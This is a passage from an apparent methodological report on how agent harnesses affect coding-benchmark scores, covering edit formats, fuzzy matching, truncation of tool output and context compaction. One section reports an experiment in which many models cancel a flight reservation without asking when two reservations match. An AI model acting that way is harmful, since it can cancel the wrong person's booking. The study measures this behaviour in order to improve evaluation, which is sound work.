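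Aider's developers found the opposite in 2023. *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo less lazy* describes 89 tasks that required moving a method out of a class. GPT-4 Turbo scored 20% with search-and-replace blocks and 61% with unified diffs. An older GPT-4 rose from 26% to 59%, figures that Bölük's post mistakenly attributes to GPT-4 Turbo. The problem at the time was that GPT-4 Turbo replaced code with comments such as "add logic here", which it did on 12 tasks with search-and-replace blocks and on 4 with diffs. Aider also told the model to omit line numbers and applied each part of the diff as a search and replace with lenient matching, whereas Glukhov and colleagues accepted a diff only if it applied strictly. The two tests therefore used different tools under the same format name, and the Aider result reflects a habit of models that are now nearly three years old.

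The evidence suggests that current models do much worse with edit formats foreign to their training, as Grok does with OpenAI's patch format. Switching between familiar formats changes scores by a few points in either direction. nwyin concludes that the edit format no longer holds current models back. The results, from 60 tasks per model and format, make this plausible for string replacement and hashline but don't show whether it holds for patches.

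An evaluator who needs one format for many models can reasonably start with exact string replacement that rejects an edit when the text to be replaced appears more than once in the file. If a model's edits often fail, the evaluator can run a small pilot of that model with a second format. Whole-file rewriting is a sensible second format for short files. Bölük quotes Cursor, which makes a coding editor, as finding that whole-file rewriting beat Aider-style diffs for files under 400 lines.

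### Fuzzy matching and silent repair

Many edit tools accept old text that does not quite match the file. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a tool that tries nine matching rules in order and stops at the first success. The first rule requires an exact match, and the second ignores spaces at the ends of lines. The third looks only for the first and last lines of the passage. If it finds several candidates, it also compares the text between those lines, but requires a similarity of just 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Later rules ignore indentation or undo escaped characters.

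Such a tool can raise a score by applying edits that a strict tool would reject. It helps models that copy text less accurately more than it helps others, so it also narrows the gap between models. It can also lower a score, as repairing faulty tool calls can, because a model that gets a success message for a misplaced edit has no reason to try again.

How often repair happens depends on the model and the format. When Aider's developers switched off their flexible matching in 2023, editing errors increased ninefold. The GPT-4 models of that time often left out comments and blank lines when they quoted code. nwyin's harness ignored differences in spacing and character encoding, but this did not change the outcome of any of the 134 edits by newer models. Of the 20 edits that failed, about 11 quoted code that did not exist and about 8 included line numbers in the old text. nwyin calls the second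 error a model bug, but if the file viewer prints the numbers next to the code, the viewer contributes to it.

In Althoubi's test, fuzzy matching raised the success rate on disturbed files from 17.6% to 97.7%, while 2.3% of edits went to the wrong place. For edits that changed more than one passage, the share of silent errors rose to 39% because each passage had less text to match. Althoubi then tried a stricter rule that excludes passages of fewer than two lines and requires a similarity of at least 0.90 and a lead of at least 0.20 over the next-best candidate. Under this rule, only one edit in 8,320 trials went wrong silently, but the tool applied just 51% of single-passage edits to disturbed files. Whether the stricter rule is worthwhile depends on how well the model recovers from a rejected edit.

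Some repairs go further than matching. According to Bölük, Cursor trained a separate 70-billion-parameter model to merge a draft edit into the file. A score obtained with such a tool depends on both models. Barbaste and colleagues found that the harness Pi can recover tool arguments from incomplete JSON. The recovered arguments may look valid even though the end of the text is missing, so Pi separately checks whether the reply was cut off. Without that check, Pi could write half a function into the file when a reply hits the output limit.

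### Did the model know the fix?

A run may fail because the model did not know the fix or because it could not express it as a valid edit. Counting rejected edits is a first step towards telling these cases apart. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified by searching the logs for the name of the string-replacement tool followed by "error" or "fail", then dividing the count by the number of tasks. The search terms have to match the wording of the tool's messages, since a message such as "No match found" contains neither word.

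In an invented example, a model attempts 200 tasks once each and solves 90, or 45%. The evaluator marks every run that had at least one rejected edit and sorts the tasks by whether the reference solution changes one place or several.

| Tasks | Runs without a rejection | Solved | Runs with a rejection | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One place to change | 80 | 60 (75%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Several places to change | 40 | 12 (30%) | 60 | 6 (10%) |
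| All | 120 | 72 (60%) | 80 | 18 (23%) |

Rescoring only the 120 runs without a rejection gives 60%, which is 15 points above the rate for all runs. Half of that difference comes from the mix of tasks, not the edit tool. Two thirds of the 120 runs were on tasks with one place to change, compared with half of the full set. Tasks that need several edits are harder and also offer more chances of a rejection. If the evaluator gives both kinds of task their original weight, the rescored rate is the average of 75% and 30%, or 52.5%.

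Even 52.5% is probably too high, because tasks of the same kind also differ in difficulty. A model may have an edit rejected because it does not know the fix, as when it quotes code that does not exist. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) found that edits failed more often in unsolved tasks because the tool found no matching string, and that weaker models had more editing failures. Both patterns would appear whether the tool caused the failures or the model did not know the fix. Runs without a rejection include some in which the model never tried to edit anything and some in which an edit silently went to the wrong place. The evaluator should count the first group separately and check for the second by comparing each requested edit with the actual change to the file.

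The evaluator can check this more directly by taking the rejected edits from each failed run, applying the new text in the evidently intended place, and running the tests. If the tests pass, the model had produced a correct fix. If the intended place is unclear, the run remains unexplained. This takes some manual work, but a random sample of 30 or 40 failed runs is usually enough to show whether editing is a major or minor cause of failure.

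### What to record about an edit tool

- The format, with the tool's full description and examples as the model receives them, and whether every model gets the same format.
- The exact version of the tool. The name "hashline" is not enough: according to *edit*, a documentation page from oh-my-pi, Bölük's hashline later became a patch language with its own grammar for constrained decoding.
- The matching rules in the order in which the tool tries them, with any similarity thresholds, and what the tool does when the old text occurs more than once.
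- What happens when one part of a larger edit fails: whether the tool applies the other parts or rejects everything.
- How the file viewer displays lines, including numbers and tags, because the model copies from it.
- Conditions that the tool's description mentions but the code may not enforce. OpenCode's edit tool claims to return an error if the model has not read the file first, yet Barbaste and colleagues found nothing in its code that keeps track of reading.
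- Other ways to change a file, such as a write command or the shell. A model that gives up on the edit tool and uses `sed` makes the tool look less important than it is.
- For each model, the number of edits requested, rejected and repaired, with the reason for each rejection. The log should keep both the text that the model wrote and the change that the tool made, because a repaired edit otherwise looks like a correct one.

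## Cutting and paging long tool output

Harnesses also change a tool's output before the model sees it. A test log or database listing can be longer than the model's whole context window, so the harness needs a rule for long results. If that rule removes a line the model needed, the run looks as if the model overlooked it.

### What a harness can do with one long result

Suppose the agent fixing the date parser runs the full test suite and gets 150,000 characters of output. The list of failed tests is at the end, and the error trace for the German dates is somewhere in the middle.

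The developer has to choose a limit on tool output and a unit to measure it in. Characters are easy to count, but the model's context window is measured in tokens, and the number of characters per token depends on the text. A limit in lines only works if the lines are short, and a minified JavaScript file can put 50,000 characters on one line.

The cut also has to fall somewhere. If the harness keeps only the beginning, the model loses the list of failed tests. If it keeps the beginning and the end, the model gets the list but not the trace. With structured data, a cut after a fixed number of characters does further damage. Take this invented result from a tool that lists processes:

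```json
{"started": [{"id": 71, "name": "backup"}], "running": [{"id": 12, "name": "web"}, {"id": 15, "name": "db"}]}
```

After a cut at 60 characters, the model receives this:

```text
{"started": [{"id": 71, "name": "backup"}], "running": [{"id
```

No program can parse the remaining text, which includes none of the running processes. A harness that cuts between records could keep one process from each list and add a count of those it left out.

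If a tool cuts a list without adding a notice, the list looks complete to the model. The notice can simply mark the cut, give the number of missing characters, or suggest a narrower command.

Finally, the harness may offer a way to get the rest. With pagination, the model can request the next part. Other harnesses save the result as a file. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes one that does this above 8,000 characters and adds a hint on how to recover the text, worded to suit the tools that the agent has. In *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026), the harness saves the complete output $y$ of every shell command and shows the model this view of it:

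$$\text{view}(y) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } |y| \le B \\ \text{head}(y) \,\|\, n \,\|\, \text{tail}(y) & \text{if } |y| > B \end{cases}$$

Here $B$ is the limit, the double bars join pieces of text, and $n$ is a notice that gives the full size of the output and the path of the file. The model can then search the file with code.

### Default limits and how often they apply

*Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) examined the cutting code in current releases of seven agent frameworks. Three do not cut tool output, so a long result can fill the context window. One cuts only its own tracing data. Two, langchain-core and smolagents, cut by position without regard to structure. Only an add-on for shell commands respects structure, by cutting between lines, and it tells the model that it has cut the output.

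The table compares those two limits with those of other harnesses. The figure for SWE-agent comes from *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026), a study of what coding agents' runs cost. Toolathlon is a benchmark of 108 office and technical tasks in 32 applications, introduced in *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025).

| Harness | Limit in characters | What happens to a longer result |
|---|---|---|
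| langchain-core 1.6.12 | 500 | Keeps the beginning |
| smolagents 1.26.0 | 20,000 | Removes the middle |
| SWE-agent | 100,000 | Cuts it and adds a marker |
| Toolathlon | 100,000 | Cuts it, but the model can search the full result or read it in pages of 10,000 characters |

Three of these harnesses would keep all of a 15,000-character result, while langchain-core would cut 97% of it. Sehgal and colleagues name the package versions but not the functions that cut the text, so langchain-core users would need to check whether the limit applies to their own agent's observations.

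In coding runs, a limit of 100,000 characters, or roughly 25,000 tokens, rarely affects a single call. Kumar and Pandey analysed 600 published runs of two open-weight models, half in SWE-agent and half in OpenHands, another coding harness. The median observation had between 118 and 286 tokens, depending on the model and harness. Edits returned 787 tokens on average, compared with 294 for reading and running commands, because the editor displays the changed passage.

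Of 56,164 observations, 518 (0.92%) contained a truncation marker, and these were spread over 367 of the 600 runs (61%). Each run had about 94 observations, so even a rare event happened nearly once per run on average. An evaluator who looks only at the share of calls could dismiss truncation as negligible when it affects most of the runs.

The real share may be higher because the published collection left out runs that reached the turn limit, including any in which an agent kept rereading a huge log until its turns ran out.

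### A fixed-length cut in a fault-finding agent

Agents whose tools return long lists hit the limit much more often. Sehgal and colleagues studied an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems. They injected a fault, recorded Linux kernel activity, and asked the agent which container was responsible. The agent explored the recording through tools that returned JSON, and its harness kept only the first 6,000 characters of each result.

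In 720 runs, the harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, about a third, and every cut result became invalid JSON. The cuts weren't needed to save space, since the largest prompt in any run had about 23,000 tokens, or 5.75% of the model's 400,000-token context window.

The tools always wrote their fields in the same order, so truncation kept removing the same ones. Sehgal and colleagues tracked two adjacent lists across 742 calls. The earlier list reached the model in 99.3% of the calls and the later list in 4.7%. Evidence of a fault that started a new process during the recording appeared in the earlier list, but evidence of a fault in a container that was already running appeared only in the later one.

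Accuracy followed the same pattern in two test applications. The agent found the culprit in 40 to 55 of 60 runs when the fault started a process, and in 0 to 24 of 60 when the container was already running. Sehgal and colleagues had previously attributed this gap to the limits of kernel recordings. The delivery figures suggest that their own harness contributed, but faults that start a process may also be easier to find. They could not settle the question by comparing accuracy before and after they repaired the cut, because they had added two analysis tools at the same time.

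They checked what the cut deletes without running a model. They applied both the old rule and a new one, which cuts between records, to the stored full text of 864 tool results from 31 runs. The old rule broke every result above the limit, and the new rule broke none. Half of the process listings exceeded the limit, compared with 1% of the short summaries. Across all calls in this sample, only 2.5% of results exceeded it, far below the third in the 720 runs, and the paper does not explain the difference.

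They also tried the old rule on a recording from a real deployment of 21 containers. The listing had 33,370 characters, more than five times the limit. The rule kept 30 of the 118 records in the earlier list and none of the 128 in the later one, which held the evidence.

### Same accuracy, more work

To test whether the cut lowers accuracy, Sehgal and colleagues put it back into the repaired harness and changed nothing else. The task was to find faults that start a process. Each variant had 15 runs (five recordings with three repeats each), except the last variant, which had 10. All figures after the number of correct answers are medians per run.

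| Variant | Correct | Tool calls | Results cut | Computations | Findings per computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired harness | 14/15 | 53 | 0 | 18 | 0.61 |
| Fixed-length cut | 15/15 | 68 | 27 | 32 | 0.34 |
| Fixed-length cut, fields in reverse order | 15/15 | 76 | 30 | 36 | 0.31 |
| Reverse order without a cut | 10/10 | 48 | 0 | 16 | 0.61 |

The cut broke 40% of the agent's results but did not reduce its accuracy. Tool calls rose by 28% with the original order of fields and by 43% with the reverse order, and input tokens rose by 5% and 14%. The agent ran nearly twice as many computations without producing more findings. The paper's abstract gives only the 43% increase, which comes from the reversed variant, not the harness that Sehgal and colleagues shipped. Small differences in calls can have other causes, since the variant without a cut used five fewer than the repaired harness,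 but the cut added 15 calls with the original order and 23 with the reverse.

Under a tight turn limit, the extra work would cause failures. A limit of 60 tool calls would have stopped at least half of the runs with the cut and at most half of those in the repaired harness. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) found a similar pattern in coding agents. When the harness deleted part of the tool output, agents could maintain their success rate by working longer, in runs up to twice the length.

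One of the predictions that Sehgal and colleagues wrote down before the runs was wrong. They expected accuracy to drop when they reversed the order of the fields, because this moved the culprit's list from the part of the output that the harness keeps to the part it deletes. The culprit was indeed missing from every listing in the logs, but the agent still named it in all 15 runs. This faulty process caused 14% of all kernel events, more than any other, so it appeared in the first rows of every sorted table that the agent computed, and the harness keeps the first rows.

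From this they derived a new rule that cutting output lowers accuracy only when the agent has no other way to find the answer. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, so it needs a test in which the agent can find the culprit only in the text that was cut.

In the real deployment, the faulty container was one of five similar ones, each with about 1.4% of the kernel events, so it did not stand out in a sorted table. Three earlier attempts to measure the cut's effect on accuracy had failed because even the repaired agent succeeded too rarely to serve as a baseline. Once Sehgal and colleagues also gave the agent more turns, it found the faulty container in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired harness and in 0 of 5 with the cut.

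The difference goes in the expected direction but could be due to chance. If the cut had no effect, all three correct runs would still fall in the repaired group about one time in eight. All 11 runs also used the same recording, so they provide little evidence about other faults. Three of the six repaired runs failed for reasons unrelated to missing data.

The study shows that a fixed-length cut can remove a whole class of evidence even when the context window is almost empty. Its evidence for the extra work is good, though it comes from one model, one harness and five recordings. It is still unclear whether the cut caused the large accuracy gap in the 720 runs.

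### Telling the model that something is missing

A notice can help only if the model acts on it. Kumar and Pandey looked at what agents did immediately after each of the 518 cuts. In 468 cases, the harness had added advice, such as searching with `grep -n`, and agents narrowed the request in their next action 76.9% of the time. In the other 50 cases, the harness had added only a marker, and agents narrowed the request 44.0% of the time. No agent repeated the same command.

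Advice may well explain the difference, but these figures are observational. The harness, the tool or the kind of output may have determined which notice appeared, and any of these could also affect the model's next step. For instance, a model can narrow a file search but may have no narrower form of a build command. The 44.0% also represents only 22 cases, and a narrower request counts as a success here whether or not it retrieved the missing text.

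In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned the notices in an experiment. For example, a user asks the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and two reservations match. An agent that cancels one without asking may cancel the wrong person's flight. The researchers used 16 such tasks and varied what the search returned. The table shows how often agents went ahead without asking, for 36 earlier models on average and for three of the newest, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

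| What the model could see | Earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| One reservation | 79% | 93–100% |
| One reservation; the tool's description mentions that it returns only the first | 84% | 38–81% |
| One reservation and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One reservation and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

A vague note didn't help the earlier models, and most of them acted on the record in view even when given an exact count. The newest models opened the second record every time they saw a count, but without any sign that it existed, they did no better than the earlier models.

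The vague note also had a drawback. The newest models held back about as often when only one reservation matched, because they couldn't tell from the note that there were no others. In an evaluation without a user to ask, this caution would look like failure. An exact count avoids the problem, so a harness that can count what it leaves out should include the number in the result itself, not only in the tool's description.

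### Whether models fetch the rest

Pagination keeps the full result available, but models may not request the rest of it. Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, examined logs from a program that connects coding agents to services such as issue trackers and shortens results above a token limit. No agent in these logs requested the second part of a result. The finding did not hold in two other collections of logs, so it describes this system and not agents in general. Sehgal and colleagues also built a way to request further pages, but every result in their test fitted on the first page, so the test could not show whether agents would use it.

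If a model reads only the first page of a tool's output, what is on that page matters a great deal, but the order within it may not matter much. Petrova and colleagues gave five models a bug report and a list of files and asked which file probably contained the relevant code. A better ranking raised the share of lists with the right file at the top from 50% to at least 70%, but no model's accuracy changed by more than three points.

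In Toolathlon, every agent could search and page through long tool results. Depending on the model, about 15% to 35% of runs included a result above the length limit, and most models succeeded less often in those runs. Li and colleagues did not compare runs with and without paging, so these figures don't show how much paging helped. The lower success rates may also reflect differences in the tasks, or a poor approach the model had already chosen, such as requesting an entire database.

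*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) describes another risk of saving output to a file. In the study, agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions using a chemistry simulator. In one condition, the harness pasted the simulator's report into the context, keeping only the beginning and end if it exceeded 100,000 characters. In the other, it saved the report as a file and gave the model a table of contents.

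When the report was in a file instead of pasted, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did not open it in 42% to 60% of runs. They answered from a smaller file that they had told the simulator to write, which contained the same values with more digits. In one case, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the smaller file gave 2.75065. The model dropped the last digits and chose 2.750, which was a wrong option. When GPT-5.2 continued from identical simulations, its accuracy was 71.2% with the pasted report and 61.8% with the file, a loss of 9.4 points (95% interval 4.6 to 14.5).

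The two Claude models in the study showed no such loss, and neither did GPT-5.4, even though it often skipped the report. An instruction that named the report as the authoritative source stopped nearly all the skipping and restored GPT-5.2's accuracy to its level with the pasted report. It also raised GPT-5.4's score by about eight points, so GPT-5.4 had a weakness in how it used the files even though its score had not dropped. Reminding the models to round correctly did not help.

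### Finding lost evidence

A run log normally contains the text the model received, so a reader cannot tell from it what the harness removed. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, ran into this problem while testing whether a lower limit on tool output saves money. Arjmandi lowered the limit from 100,000 bytes to 30,000 on twelve coding tasks. Costs hardly changed, and an early version of the paper concluded that truncation did not explain the cost differences between harnesses. But the logs kept only the first 2,000 characters of each result, so nobody could tell whether any result had reached either limit. The revised paper calls the test inconclusive.

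For each tool call, the harness should store the tool's complete output, the exact text delivered to the model, the length of each, and whether the output was cut. It should store the complete output outside the agent's container, because an agent that can read the stored output has a different interface from one that cannot.

An evaluator who keeps both versions can test a cutting rule before running any models, as Sehgal and colleagues did with their 864 results. For structured output, it is useful to count how often each field survives. An average over all fields would have hidden the contrast between 4.7% and 99.3%.

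After a run has failed, the evaluator can search for the evidence that the task depends on, such as the name of the faulty container or the line with the error:

- If it is missing from the complete outputs, the agent never made the call that would have produced it. The evaluator should still check whether an earlier cut hid the clue that would have led there.
- If it is in a complete output but in none of the delivered texts, the harness removed it or left it in a file that the model didn't open.
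- If the model received it and still gave a wrong answer, the cut is probably not to blame, although broken JSON around the evidence may have made it hard to use.

Zhang, Chundur and colleagues used a similar search to locate the failures in their chemistry runs. A search for exact text can miss evidence written differently, such as a number with more digits, and it can match a number that means something else. The team read 58 runs by hand and found that the automatic labels were right in 52.

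The evaluator should check successful runs in the same way, because the kernel agent lost 40% of its results and still gave correct answers. If the search shows that the harness often removed needed evidence, the evaluator can rerun the affected tasks with a higher limit or with output cut between records, and compare tool calls as well as success.

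## Deciding what stays in the context as a run grows long

An agent can run out of context even if every tool result is short. The harness normally resends the whole history at each turn, so a run of a hundred turns may exceed the model's context window, and the provider charges for the old text every time. Many harnesses therefore remove or rewrite part of the history during the run, which developers often call compaction.

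### The policies and their parameters

Without context management, a run ends in an error once its history exceeds the context window. Rombaut found this policy in mini-SWE-agent. The policy's only parameter is the window size, which an evaluator can set below the model's maximum.

A sliding window keeps the instructions, the task and as many recent turns as fit within a token budget. It drops older turns completely, including the model's own reasoning.

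Observation masking keeps the reasoning and tool calls but replaces old observations with a short placeholder, such as a note that eight lines are missing. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko et al., 2025) describes it with a window of $M$ turns. At turn $t$, the context includes the observations from turns $t-M$ to $t-1$ in full and only a placeholder for each earlier one. The history still grows because the reasoning and calls remain, but more slowly.

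In summarization, a language model rewrites the older turns. The version that Lindenbauer and colleagues tested runs once $N + M$ turns have accumulated since the last summary. It passes the previous summary and the oldest $N$ of these turns to the summarizer, and leaves the last $M$ unchanged. The summarizer and its prompt are parameters too. Their prompt, adapted from OpenHands, instructs the summarizer to record the user's requirements, finished and unfinished work, the state of the code, failing tests and changes made. The summary may omit details that fit none of these categories.

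A harness can also combine policies, for example by masking first and summarizing only if the history is still too long. Some harnesses store the removed text and give the model a tool to retrieve it.

All of these policies affect prompt caching, under which providers charge much less for the opening tokens of a request if they match those of an earlier request. A sliding window or a mask changes old text at almost every turn, and providers charge full price for everything after the change. SWE-agent has a polling setting that, according to Rombaut, moves the mask only once every few turns. This saves money, but the number of complete observations then varies from turn to turn.

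### A 40-turn run under masking and summarization

Suppose the agent fixing the date parser needs 40 turns. At turn 9 it runs the tests and gets the error trace for the German dates. The table shows how the earlier turns appear in the model's context, with $M = 10$ for masking and $N = 21$ and $M = 10$ for summarization.

| Before turn | Masking | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Turns 1–10 in full | Turns 1–10 in full |
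| 31 | Observations 1–20 hidden, turns 21–30 in full | Turns 1–30 in full |
| 32 | Observations 1–21 hidden, turns 22–31 in full | Summary of turns 1–21, turns 22–31 in full |
| 40 | Observations 1–29 hidden, turns 30–39 in full | Summary of turns 1–21, turns 22–39 in full |

At turn 32, the model sees the last ten turns in full under both policies. Masking also keeps the record that it ran the tests at turn 9 and what it concluded afterwards, but hides the trace. Summarization replaces the first 21 turns with a summary, which may or may not include the error message.

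The two policies differ more just before and well after this point. At turn 31, masking has hidden 20 observations, while summarization has hidden none. At turn 40, the model sees 10 full turns with masking and 18 with summarization. The second summary would come before turn 53, so this run has only one.

In Lindenbauer and colleagues' preliminary runs, observations made up about 84% of the tokens in an average SWE-agent turn. If every turn in the example were average, the masked history at turn 32 would be about 43% as long as the full one, not counting prompts and placeholders.

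### The JetBrains experiment in SWE-agent

Lindenbauer and colleagues compared the two policies against no context management on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using the settings from the example and a limit of 250 turns. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

| Model | Solved: none | Masking | Summaries | Cost: none | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
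| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 | 15.0 | 16.0 | $1.12 | $0.55 | $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0 | 24.6 | 24.8 | $0.51 | $0.46 | $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4 | 54.8 | 53.8 | $1.29 | $0.61 | $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 | 35.6 | 36.0 | $0.41 | $0.18 | $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4 | 36.4 | 31.4 | $0.56 | $0.24 | $0.25 |

Both policies roughly halved the cost for every configuration except Qwen3-32B with thinking. Half of that model's runs lasted 15 turns or fewer, so they ended before turn 32, when the first summary would have occurred.

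In the first four rows, success changed by at most 3.2 points and every 95% interval includes zero, though losses of up to about five points remain possible. But Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking lost 4 points when masking was used (95% interval 0.2 to 7.8) and 9 when summaries were used (5.2 to 13.0). These drops contradict Lindenbauer and colleagues' general conclusion that context management does not significantly reduce success.

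The drops also change whether thinking appears to help Gemini. Without context management, thinking raises its score from 32.8% to 40.4%, but with summaries, thinking lowers it from 36.0% to 31.4%. An evaluator who tested only one policy could therefore reach either conclusion, depending on the policy.

Summaries also made some runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking turned off averaged 52 turns with summaries, 44 with masking and 50 with no context management. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. They also tried prompting the summarizer to criticize the agent's progress, but this made runs even longer and did not increase success. Because the limit was as high as 250 turns, the extra turns mostly just raised the cost of a run.

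The best value of $M$ depends on the harness. Lindenbauer and colleagues chose $M = 10$ for SWE-agent from a single experiment on 150 tasks with GPT-4.1-mini. When they used the same value in OpenHands, on 50 tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, success fell sharply, and masking matched summarization only at $M = 58$. This is probably because SWE-agent removes failed attempts with syntax errors from the history while OpenHands keeps them, so ten turns in OpenHands contain less useful information.

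In a small test with Qwen3-Coder 480B on 50 tasks, a combined policy cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarization alone. It masked observations from the start and summarized only after many more turns, with $N = 43$. With $N = 21$, the combination lost its cost advantage, so a policy's name is of little use without its parameter values.

### Five policies and four window sizes

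SWE-agent's limits in the JetBrains experiment came from the models' own windows, of 122,000 tokens or more. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, varied the window itself. They built a harness in which they could change one part at a time, and tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and Mistral Medium 3.5 on SWE-bench Verified and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each model had windows of 32,000, 64,000, 96,000 and 128,000 tokens and five policies, or tiers:

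- **T0:** no management.
- **T1:** masking of long observations once the history reaches 85% of the usable window.
- **T2:** the same masking, with a tool called `recall_event` that returns the original text.
- **T3:** summarization at 85%, without masking.
- **T4:** masking with recall at 60%, then summarization if the history still reaches 85%.

The harness never shortens the instructions, the task or the latest turns, which may fill up to 30% of the window. The model under test writes its own summaries. The table compares percentage success rates on SWE-bench Verified under T0 and T4.

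| Model | 32,000 tokens, T0 | 32,000 tokens, T4 | 128,000 tokens, T0 | 128,000 tokens, T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 9.4 | 21.2 | 24.8 | 25.2 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 11.4 | 42.2 | 40.2 | 44.0 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 6.4 | 55.6 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 12.6 | 63.8 | 67.4 | 68.6 |

With a small context window and no context management, the largest Nemotron model came last, behind a model with about a twentieth of its parameters. Most of these runs ended while the agent was still looking for the right code.

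Averaged over the models and T1 to T4, the gain from context management on SWE-bench Verified was 35.7 points with the smallest window and fell to 15.9, 5.5 and 2.7 points as the window grew. The corresponding gains on Terminal-Bench were 9.5, 7.5, 4.8 and 2.8 points. From the smallest window to the largest, the share of unmanaged runs that overflowed fell from 78.7% to 8.7% on SWE-bench Verified and from 61.0% to 12.1% on Terminal-Bench, while no managed run overflowed. The gains shrank as overflow became less common, which supports Fan and colleagues' explanation that management helps mainly by preventing overflow from ending runs.

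The choice among T1 to T4 affected cost more than success. With the smallest window, Nemotron-3 550B solved between 51.4% and 58.4% of the SWE-bench tasks, while the cost per task ranged from $1.25 with summaries to $2.70 with masking and recall. T4 cost the least on average. Fan and colleagues ran each setting only once per task, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, especially on Terminal-Bench.

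Context management halved the cost in SWE-agent but not here. With the largest window, Nemotron-3 550B cost $2.33 per SWE-bench task under T4 and $2.08 with no management. The savings probably differ mainly because Fan and colleagues' policies don't change the history until the window is at least 60% full, whereas masking with $M = 10$ starts at turn 12 in every run. Unmanaged runs that overflow also cost little because they end early.

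### Models rarely retrieve what the harness removed

The recall tool made almost no difference to success. In 32 comparisons between T2 and T1, success was higher with recall in 15, lower in 14 and the same in 3. In more than half of the settings that offered the tool, no model called it. Average use fell from 0.54 calls per task with the smallest window to 0.007 with the largest. Nemotron-3 30B used it most, about four times per task on Terminal-Bench with the smallest window, but solved three fewer tasks than without it.

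Even so, the models may have needed the old text. The placeholder also listed reading the file or running the command again as options, and in a coding task this usually gives the same information in a more current form. A recall tool may be more useful where a second call is impossible or returns something else.

The printed templates also appear to contain a mistake. The note around each summary tells the model it can retrieve the original text with `recall_event`, but Fan and colleagues list the note for T3, which does not have that tool. If they ran the template as printed, a model under T3 may have wasted turns trying to call it.

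### Shortening the history without a summarizer

With repeated summarization, each new summary is based on earlier summaries, so errors can accumulate. *CLIFFCOMPACTION* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) proposes fixed rules for shortening the history instead. When the history reaches a token limit, the program keeps the instructions, the task and the latest turns. From older turns, it keeps the first 300 characters of the model's reasoning, a short form of each tool call, and tool results of up to 500 characters, and it deletes longer results.

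The program also deletes whatever remained from the previous round. If $L_t$ stands for the turns since the last compaction and $C_t$ for the shortened text that replaces them, the two approaches differ in one term:

$$\text{summarization: } C_t = f(C_{t-1}, L_t) \qquad \text{CliffCompaction: } C_t = g(L_t)$$

Text from a turn is lost after two compactions unless the model has repeated it since. Nguyen and colleagues accept this loss because they think a mostly correct summary, which the model relies on instead of checking the files again, is riskier than an obvious gap.

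On SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent, Kimi K2.6 solved 73.9% of tasks with its full window, 73.3% with a limit of 32,000 tokens, 71.9% with 16,000 and 67.6% with 8,000. This agrees with Fan and colleagues' finding that a managed agent can work in a small window. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the same model solved 59.2% with its full window in Terminus 2. With a smaller limit, the policy made a difference:

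| Token limit | Terminus 2's own summaries | CliffCompaction |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| 16,000 | 55.5% | 61.4% |
| 8,000 | 43.0% | 50.0% |

The best policy's advantage at 32,000 tokens is uncertain, because Nguyen and colleagues designed that policy themselves and results vary by up to four points between repeated runs. On SWE-bench Verified with a 16,000-token limit, all four policies they compared scored within 2.6 points of one another. A sliding window scored slightly higher than the others but cost 7% to 9% more than no management, because it kept invalidating the cache.

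### Letting the model manage its own context

In *CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026), the model decides what to remove from its context. One tool replaces the history with a summary that the model writes, and another replaces individual tool results with one-line notes. A paragraph in the prompt explains when to use them. The researchers tested seven models in long sessions that mixed programming exercises, scientific coding problems, facts to remember and rules to follow, first with these tools and then with no context management.

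The models behaved differently under identical instructions. In three sessions of 101 to 115 turns each, Claude Opus 5.5 summarized its history 11 times in total and cut its cost by 43%. It solved 77 of 80 steps in the scientific problems with the tools and all 80 without them. GPT-6 Astra summarized 25 times and cut its cost by 48%, but solved 71 steps with the tools and 76 without them. Claude Haiku 5.5 never summarized, and its cost barely changed.

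Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 65 steps with the tools and 73 without them, but it used them in only one of its three sessions, so a loss of several steps may be due to chance. Offering such tools also tests whether the model uses them well, which the evaluator may not intend to measure.

Busch and colleagues also ran two of the models in commercial and open-source harnesses. The table shows averages for Claude Opus 5.5 over the same three sessions, except that the second column gives the largest context in any one session.

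| Harness and window | Largest context in tokens | Cost per session | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 1 million tokens | 688,000 | $14.34 | 97.5% |
| Claude Code, default | 277,000 | $9.35 | 97.8% |
| Claude Code, 200,000 tokens | 169,000 | $7.31 | 97.8% |
| CTXAgent | 80,000 | $4.80 | 96.9% |

They conclude that "cost moves while success does not". The table fits this, but the sessions were easy for a strong model. The harnesses lost only one planted fact across all the sessions, so the test could not show which harness retains facts best.

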